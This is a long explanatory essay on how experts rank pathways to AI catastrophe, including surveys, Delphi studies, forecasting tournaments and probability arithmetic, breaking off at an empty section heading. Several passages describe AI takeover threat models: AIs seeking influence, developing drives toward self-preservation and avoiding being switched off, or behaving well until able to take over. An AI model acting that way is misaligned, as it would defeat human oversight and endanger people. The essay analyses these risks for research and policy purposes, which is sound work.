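# Ranking pathways to AI catastrophe when experts disagree about which is most likely

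## What a pathway to AI catastrophe is and what it means to rank pathways

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that building or using AI systems leads to harm on a global scale, up to and including human extinction. Early writing on the subject dealt mostly with one pathway, in which a machine far more capable than people escapes their control. Researchers now describe several different pathways, including engineered pandemics, wars that AI makes more destructive, and a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines. They disagree, often sharply, about which is most likely.

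The disagreement matters in practice because money, staff and political attention are limited, and a safeguard against one pathway may do nothing against another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define the phrase. They also find few methods for comparing the importance of catastrophic scenarios. Part of the difficulty is vocabulary, because two people who rank "the risks of AI" may be ranking different kinds of thing by different measures.

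### Pathways, scenarios, risk sources and endpoints

Suppose two companies are competing to release the best AI model for biology, and one of them skips a month of safety testing. A small extremist group uses that company's model to help design a virus. The virus kills 40 million people worldwide before a vaccine arrives, after which humanity recovers.

That story is a scenario, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* as an ordered chain of events that leads from a single hazard to a concrete harm. A well-made scenario also includes the conditions that had to exist beforehand and the barriers that might have prevented the harm, such as the skipped tests.

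The pathway is the general route that the story follows, in this case people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. A story about an attack on power grids instead of a virus would be a different scenario on the same pathway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) traces pathways either forwards from what a system can do or backwards from the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes a flowchart for each of six risks. Chin warns that each chart shows only one scenario among many, so finding a chart implausible is not enough to refute the pathway. People can also believe in a pathway without having a scenario to offer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026 over the danger of extinction, conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (ABC News, *A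 look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026).

The race between the two companies is a risk source, which international standards define as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) classes some sources as hazards, which are inherently harmful once something releases them, like a pathogen or high voltage. Others, like poor data or confusion about who has authority to decide, cause harm indirectly. A race also causes harm indirectly, and it can contribute to several pathways at once, because the same haste that put a dangerous biology model on the market could put an uncontrollable one there.

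Published lists of AI risks often mix sources with pathways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use and rogue AIs are pathways, while racing and careless organisations are sources that can contribute to either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, including both "competitive dynamics" and "weapons & cyberattacks". Because the first can contribute to the second, ranking them against each other partly compares a cause with its effect.

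An endpoint is the state in which a scenario leaves the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints. In extinction, no humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild an adequate civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. None of the three implies another, and the pandemic above reaches none of them. To turn it into an extinction scenario, an author would have to add a mechanism that also kills the scattered survivors, and evidence for the earlier steps would not be evidence for that mechanism.

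### The pathways in common use

Six pathways recur in the literature. The short descriptions that *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) gave the researchers it surveyed still work well for most of them.

The oldest pathway is takeover by a single AI that has goals hostile to humanity and rapidly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. This is the story most readers remember from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) analyses a version in which people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it holds a decisive advantage over them.

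Takeover can also come from many systems. In a scenario from Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, developers accidentally train numerous AIs to seek influence, and these AIs fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* (2021) defines AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition covers takeover by one system or by many.

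In gradual disempowerment, firms and governments hand one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper or better. Each handover may be sensible on its own, and no seizure of power is needed. In Chin's example, AI displaces human labour until people can no longer earn a living. Clarke and his co-authors describe a similar pathway, in which AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about.

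In an AI-worsened war, humans do the fighting, with nuclear or other weapons, but the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry in particular about automated warfare, where an accident could escalate before a person could step in.

Misuse is the pathway in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The AI may work exactly as its makers intended. The usual examples are biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

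Concentration of power is the pathway in which AI lets a small group gather wealth and control, perhaps irreversibly if the group can also automate surveillance and censorship. The harm is lasting rule by that group, which may happen without killing anyone.

The borders between these pathways are partly a matter of taste. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* treats war waged with AI as a kind of misuse, since humans make the decisions, whereas Clarke et al. keep war separate. Such choices can determine which pathway ranks first. Suppose an expert gives misuse 25%, takeover by one system 20%, takeover by many systems 20%, war 15%, and everything else 20%. Misuse ranks first. If the two takeover pathways are merged, takeover ranks first with 40%, even though the expert's estimates haven't changed. If war is also counted as misuse, takeover and misuse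 tie at 40%.

### Where catastrophe begins

Researchers have not agreed on how much harm makes a disaster a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, or more than 100 billion US dollars in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Chin refers to several million deaths, and a threshold of 10 million would be just as defensible. Forecasting tournaments have used 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, and the strictest studies count only extinction.

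These are very different events. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than 100 billion dollars of damage, so a single storm has crossed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem of treating such events as equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and that small changes to the scale could have moved individual risks across the 10% line they used for comparison.

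Moving the threshold can also reverse an order. Take some invented figures for the next thirty years:

| Deaths exceed | Chance through misuse | Chance through misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 2% |
| 10 million | 6% | 2% |
| 800 million | 1% | 1.4% |
| Extinction (no survivors) | 0.1% | 1% |

Misuse is a greater danger than takeover in the first two rows but a lesser one in the last two. This reversal requires only the assumption that most attacks using AI stop well short of killing everyone, while takeovers are seldom partial.

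Death counts leave out some outcomes. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls an event an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that humanity could realistically reach. He argues that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would qualify, though he grants that this is open to question. Barrett and Baum, by contrast, assume for their model that humanity losing control of its destiny is not in itself catastrophic. That assumption excludes gradual disempowerment from the list before anyone has estimated its probability.

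Even the phrase "due to AI" is ambiguous. Clarke and his co-authors counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if someone had built one. They replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed it was unclear whether their respondents had understood this.

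### Four things a ranking can order

The conditional probability of a pathway is the chance that it caused an AI catastrophe, supposing one has happened. Clarke and his co-authors asked for this probability. If the list covers every cause without overlap, the answers add up to 100% however likely a catastrophe is, so a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% can give identical answers.

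Absolute probability is the chance that a pathway leads to a catastrophe within a stated period. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates covering a five-year period.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, so a rare but enormous loss can rank above a likelier, smaller one. The benefit of extra effort is how much one more unit of work, such as another billion dollars of spending, would reduce expected harm.

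The table below adds gradual disempowerment to the invented figures above. Catastrophe here means more than 1 million deaths or a civilisation-scale loss of another kind, and each catastrophe has exactly one cause.

| Pathway | Absolute probability of catastrophe | Conditional probability, given an existential catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected deaths averted by an extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
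| Misuse | 10% (1st) | 10% (3rd) | 50 million (2nd) | 5 million (1st) |
| Misaligned takeover | 2% (3rd) | 30% (2nd) | 100 million (1st) | 2 million (2nd) |
| Gradual disempowerment | 4% (2nd) | 60% (1st) | 1 million (3rd) | 0.2 million (3rd) |

Each column ranks the pathways in a different order. The chance that a pathway ends in an existential catastrophe is 0.5% for misuse, 1.5% for takeover and 3% for gradual disempowerment, which adds up to 5%. Each pathway's conditional probability is its share of that 5%.

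Absolute and conditional probability would rank the pathways in the same order if both used the same definition of catastrophe. Dividing the absolute figures by their total of 16% gives shares of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, with misuse still first. The rankings differ only because the conditional column assumes a more severe event. Such a difference is easy to overlook when comparing real studies. Clarke and his co-authors conditioned on existential catastrophe, while Saeri and colleagues asked about a million deaths.

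Takeover ranks first in the expected-deaths column, although it is the least probable of the three pathways, because it would kill so many people. Gradual disempowerment ranks last there because the column counts only deaths. It would probably rank first if the column measured the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Rankings also depend on the measure in real data, though less strongly. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave competitive dynamics a slightly higher average severity than power centralisation but a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6% against 18.0%), though both gaps are too small to support firm conclusions.

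The column for extra effort assumes that a further billion dollars would remove 10% of the expected deaths from misuse, 2% of those from takeover and 20% of those from gradual disempowerment. A funder needs this column most, and it is the hardest to fill in. Clarke and his co-authors say they did not try to learn what respondents thought about interventions. Saeri and colleagues came closer by asking for a second set of estimates, which assumed that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The estimates that started highest fell the most. But the study could not show whether experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or whether the higher estimates just had more room to fall, and it did not estimate what the measures would cost.

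### Two rules for combining probabilities

Engineers who study rare disasters often draw a fault tree. They start with the event they want to avoid and work back to its causes, joining them with AND where every cause is necessary and with OR where any one is enough. They calculate probability differently for each kind of join. According to Jackson and colleagues, fault trees were first used on a large scale in a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

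For "all of these", multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Barrett and Baum draw takeover by a superintelligence this way, with six conditions that must all hold. A superintelligence must be possible, someone must build the seed AI, containment must fail, human attempts to give the AI safe goals must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

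The words "given A" are essential. As Sienicki and Sienicki stress, the conditions need not be independent, so long as each later figure assumes the earlier conditions are met. Multiplying the unconditional chances would assume independence. The same rule applies to the step from a catastrophe to its endpoint. If misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 5% of such catastrophes are existential, the chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse is 0.5%.

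For "any of these", add the chances and subtract the overlap, so as not to count it twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The table gives absolute probabilities of 10%, 2% and 4%. If the pathways never overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe is the sum, 16%. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.96, or about 84.7%, so the chance of at least one is 15.3%. If the two rarer catastrophes only ever occurred alongside one from misuse, the chance would be 10%. Determining how much real pathways overlap requires evidence beyond these probabilities.

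Adding a necessary condition to a pathway never raises its calculated probability, and adding an alternative route never lowers it. An analyst who models takeover as six steps that must all occur, and misuse as a dozen separate ways to do harm, has therefore biased the comparison toward misuse before estimating any probabilities.

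## How far experts disagree about the pathways

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 of them replied. The survey is dated, since it came more than two years before ChatGPT, but respondents gave a separate conditional probability for each of five pathways, with a sixth option for anything else.

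### Similar medians, opposed people

Respondents disagreed widely about which pathway is most likely. Each of the five scenarios (takeover by one AI, takeover by many AIs, AIs that pursue easy-to-measure goals, war, and misuse) had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The median answers don't show this disagreement, because they were between 10% and 12.5% for all five scenarios, with 20% for "other".

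An invented panel of five people shows how both things can be true. The figures are percentages.

| Respondent | One AI | Many AIs | Easy-to-measure goals | War | Misuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

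Nobody on this panel thinks the scenarios are equally likely. Each scenario has one firm believer and two people who rule it out, yet the medians are almost the same as those of the real survey. The panel's averages, 16% for each scenario and 20% for "other", also fall between 15% and 25%, as all the real averages did. A funder who saw only the bottom row might split the money evenly, which all five panel members would consider a mistake.

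The actual medians also suggest that the researchers disagreed about which scenarios were most likely. The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, but they would have added up to 100% if all 75 researchers had given identical answers. Some of the shortfall may come from people who skipped a scenario, because the instructions told them not to estimate any they had thought about for less than an hour. But medians also fall short when people put most of their probability on different scenarios. For the same reason, the median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a total of 50%, although the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most.

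Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), the median confidence was 2. Many had also changed their views, with 69% saying they now gave the single-superintelligence scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. "Other" came first, which makes it harder to draw a ranked list from the results, because most of the scenarios people described under that heading had no public write-up.

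People mostly enter this field because the risk already worries them, so the survey is poor evidence about AI researchers in general. It is better evidence that people who share this worry still rank the pathways differently.

### A larger panel and a longer list

Saeri and colleagues ran a much bigger exercise, a Delphi study, between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds, and between rounds they see what the others answered and why. This should remove misunderstandings and leave the real disagreements. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

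The 24 risks come from a catalogue that merges 74 earlier frameworks, so it includes discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy as well as weapons and misaligned AI. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the period to late 2030, from negligible (scored 1) to catastrophic (scored 5). The third level meant 1 to 99 deaths and the fourth meant more than that, up to the threshold for catastrophe. The levels had parallel definitions for money, rights, democracy and other kinds of harm. The experts did this twice, first assuming business as usual, with no new AI-specific safeguards, and then assuming pragmatic measures were in place.

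These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
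| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The severity scores of the top five differ by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The rule for choosing the five matters more. They were chosen by average severity, which counts middling harms as well as catastrophes. That rule includes false information but leaves out misaligned AI, although the experts gave misaligned AI roughly a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, clearly above the figure for false information.

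The highest-ranked risks change when experts assume that pragmatic measures are taken. Competitive dynamics drops to 7%, and the only risks still above 10% are dangerous capabilities, weapons, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Some of the apparent disagreement about AI may therefore be disagreement about what governments will do. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of these measures short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured quite different policies.

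The rows are also hard to compare because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Thirty-four people claimed expertise in environmental harm, against 120 for dangerous capabilities, and the first group may be more pessimistic. The categories overlap too. An AI that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", which covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The ratings therefore don't cleanly compare misuse with misaligned takeover.

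One question avoided the problem of separate panels, because every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Nearly three-quarters of the experts left out even the most common choice, and its share was only about twice the 12.5% each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

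After three rounds of reading one another's reasons, the experts roughly agreed on the median expected harm, which clustered around the third level of the scale, "substantial". They disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic harm is, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Some thought misalignment was unlikely but potentially sudden and catastrophic, while others denied that AI has goals of its own in any real sense and attributed the harm to the human values built into it.

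That pattern is a particular problem for ranking catastrophes, because they lie in the tail, where discussion produced the least agreement.

### Who answers, and what the numbers can be compared with

Saeri and colleagues report that people could nominate themselves for the panel, which probably attracted those who were more worried. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. About four in five participants were from Europe or North America. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. Each specialist judged the risks closest to their own work.

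Self-selection can shift survey answers a lot. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band when the audience of a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question. AI progressed for more than two years between the surveys, and the wording and answer format changed slightly. But the Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so it was not a random sample.

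Someone could consistently accept both the Delphi study's 21.5% and a much smaller probability of extinction, because the study's threshold is far lower. A loss of 100 billion dollars meets it even if nobody dies. The team had to raise that figure from 10 billion during testing, because some risks already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments, which use a threshold of 800 million deaths, have produced estimates for 2030 of only 0.01% to 0.35%.

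The Delphi percentages are also averages, while the headline figure in most extinction surveys is a median. The 1,321 researchers' answers had a median of 5% but an average of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Adding up the 24 Delphi percentages would not give a total risk, since the risks overlap and probably rise and fall together.

Two more surveys from 2026 show how much which pathway ranks first depends on the respondents' profession and the question asked. In February, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Of the 59, 43 said the field should direct more effort to takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average,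 respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards less.

In these answers, respondents ranked pathways by how much extra effort would help. One wanted less spending on preventing AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it anyway. Critics in the discussion below the survey doubted that the group was representative. One complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them widely read memos promoting the priority that came first. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had decided which memos got most attention, and that many had formed their views beforehand. Both accounts could be partly right, and the published results are not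 enough to tell how much each explains the ranking.

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) conducted between April and July 2026, 72% of respondents placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States, more than chose any other threat. Automated disinformation came next. This ranking does not mean that respondents dismiss loss of control. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a third of them expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. In the same survey, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. These answers are compatible because ranking threats to one country's security is a different task from judging threats to humanity.

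### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tried to get experts to debate their disagreements, which perhaps existed only because they had never done so. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in short-term tournaments) and half specialists in the risks concerned. They answered 59 questions, first alone, then in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and later in mixed groups. A typical participant spent dozens of hours on this.

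Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that congressional hearings and policy workshops already depend on estimates of these risks, but hardly anyone states theirs. He says the tournament was meant to at least make such estimates explicit, even if both groups turned out to be wrong.

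The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Individuals differed far more than the groups did. A reader commenting on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that the middle 90% of participants ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people would be.

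In April and May 2023, a smaller follow-up on AI, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly what divides them. The two sides looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

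Rosenberg and colleagues did not find a question that would settle the dispute. The two sides did not move much closer, and the team calculated that answering one of the best near-term questions would close the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the team's own summary, attributes the dispute mainly to different long-run expectations and worldviews. It finds little sign that people had failed to engage with the other side's arguments, or that their expectations for the next few years differed greatly.

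Experts disagree partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about that longer period and a broader set of very bad outcomes, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The broader definition accounts for some of the convergence, so we can't conclude that the groups differ only over timing. But a sceptic who expects the danger to take centuries has good reason to rank it low for this century, and may still agree about how it would happen.

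Forecasts also depend heavily on the severity of the harm. In May and June 2026 a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, slightly higher than the median expert's 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, then from military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. This order is plausible for a threshold as low as 50 deaths but would make little sense for extinction.

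For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the panel's answers depended heavily on the speed of progress:

| Median expert: chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Two experts who agree on every entry in this table could still give very different overall risks, just because they expect different rates of progress. In their written reasons, forecasters also disagreed about what happens between a serious accident and mass death. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything on that scale could happen, but others did not count on it.

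That second disagreement affects how experts rank the pathways. Warnings help most where harm builds up through visible accidents, as it might with cyberattacks or failing infrastructure. They help much less if a misaligned AI behaves well until it can take over, or if humans lose influence slowly, without any alarming event. An expert who expects society to learn from disasters will therefore tend to move the pathways with visible accidents down the list and leave the others where they are.

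### Where the arguments part

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied the beliefs behind people's estimates of existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

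The split predicts which pathways a person fears as well as how much they worry. Someone who is sure that AI will remain a tool has little reason to fear misaligned takeover, but can fear people misusing AI as much as anyone else does. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the top misconception was that catastrophe comes from rogue AI, when it might come from structural harms that accumulate slowly. A single question about the overall probability of doom would not have revealed these disagreements about pathways.

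Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents said they were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents who knew the research on scalable oversight (how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

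The evidence for this explanation is limited. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlates only weakly (0.23 in size) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read the safety literature. Field also gave respondents one of four short passages to read, chosen at random, and their opinions hardly changed, though a passage that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

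Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed a much larger but unusual body of argument, the Lex Fridman Podcast's interviews with many well-known AI researchers and executives. The revised version covers episodes up to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's case into premises, including unstated ones, and to pair optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. The models then searched each pair for premises that contradict each other. A contradiction counts as a root if resolving it would make others disappear.

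One pair of experts is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of catastrophe below 1%, and the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who has put it at 99%. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast), whether a population of good AIs could make failures recoverable (a causal claim), and whether the historical record of successful countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance (which the researchers class as a dispute about fact). Four further disagreements follow from the forecast about gradual arrival.

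Across 7,477 such pairs, the roots were distributed as follows. The shares for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises | What could reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (how things work) | 40.1% | 28.6% | Research and critical tests |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 10.7% | Evidence as it accumulates |
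| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 38.6% | Better data |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | Reframing or negotiation |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5% | Translation between vocabularies |

Speakers spend much of their time on facts, but facts make up only half as large a share of the root disagreements as they do of the premises. Causes and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Truong and colleagues describe the causal dispute as one between design and emergence, over whether makers can anticipate what an AI will do or whether it will develop abilities and failures they can't foresee. This is close to Field's division between tool and agent, although the two studies used very different methods.

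One objection is that podcast guests keep quiet about their values, so transcripts will understate moral conflict. Truong and colleagues reply that their method also recovers unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises it found. They also point to the adversarial collaboration, where participants had months of direct argument in which to reveal hidden values, and their dispute was still about causal models and forecasts. I find the second reply stronger because it does not depend on using a language model to infer what a speaker left unsaid. However, the podcast guests were arguing about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and seldom about which pathway is most likely. Values could matter more in disputes about pathways, where someone has to decide whether a stable dictatorship is worse than a pandemic.

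### Disagreements that evidence could reduce

Forecasts about the pace of AI progress offer the best chance of narrowing the disagreement, because time will settle them even if nobody does more research. If the expert panel is right, knowing which scenario we are in would change the risk for this century by a factor of about five. It would also affect the split among safety leaders over misaligned takeover, since their views followed their expectations about timing. But in the adversarial collaboration, answering even a good near-term question would make only about a percentage point of difference, so the effect may be small.

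Researchers need experiments to resolve causal disputes. They can test whether AI systems acquire a drive to avoid being switched off, and under what training, and the results bear on the choice between tool and agent. But they cannot observe a system much more capable than people before one exists. A sceptic can therefore accept every result from today's models but deny that it applies to such a system, and a worried researcher can do the same with reassuring results. The dispute about whether small disasters would prompt effective action is easier to study because other industries have had many disasters.

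Better questions would remove some of the spread, even without new evidence. The safety leaders' comments show that they interpreted a question about "permanent human disempowerment" in different ways. One did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. Another excluded deliberately handing power to a successor species that kept many of our values. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

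## Three cases for putting one pathway first

Some researchers confidently rank one pathway first and can explain why. The best known expect misaligned AI to take over. Others expect people to cause a catastrophe by using AI against each other before any AI could act alone. Still others expect humans to lose their influence so slowly that nobody resists in time.

### Misaligned takeover

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Writing as So8res (2022), he argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that most possible futures end in ruin and only a few in survival. He had noticed that people thought he believed the reverse, that few futures end in catastrophe but humanity would somehow reach one of them.

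On his account, survival has many requirements. There must be a way to use an early AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) to stop anyone else from destroying the world. A leading developer must know of this plan, accept it and have time to carry it out, which probably requires a lead of several years or rivals who hold back. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. The first developer to build AGI must have managers who can tell a real safety solution from a fake one under great pressure, and staff who don't leak the technology.

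Humanity needs all of these, so any one failure can be enough for ruin. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% but gives no figures for the separate groups. Ruin can be that likely even if no single group is hopeless. If each of the three had a 46% chance of going well once the earlier ones had, the chance of survival would be just under 10%. He calls the list a toy model, and grants that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another and that success in one makes success in the others more likely.

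The 90% covers misalignment only. Soares left misuse out because, in a world that had cleared all these hurdles, he would expect the people in charge to be fairly reasonable, and the remaining dangers look moderate and manageable to him. That reasoning covers misuse of a well-aligned AGI but not an attack using a weaker model before AGI arrives. His ranking still holds if misalignment causes ruin in more than 90% of futures, because all other causes combined could then account for less than 10%. Someone who gives misaligned takeover a 10% chance can't rely on this argument and has to estimate the other pathways before ranking them.

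Soares also rejects the idea that he is multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss. In October 2026 he gave better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case for the danger of unaligned AGI. It argues that AI ability will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethal. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue the point about goals at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they start from the fact that developers do not write goals into an AI. Developers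 adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, which shapes how the system behaves in training but does not settle which goals it has. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy, but those people went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet and has none. An AI with more power than it had in training might likewise pursue something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. It could do this without hating anyone, just as people who destroy orangutans' forests mostly want the land and bear the orangutans no ill will.

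### Predicting the winner without the moves

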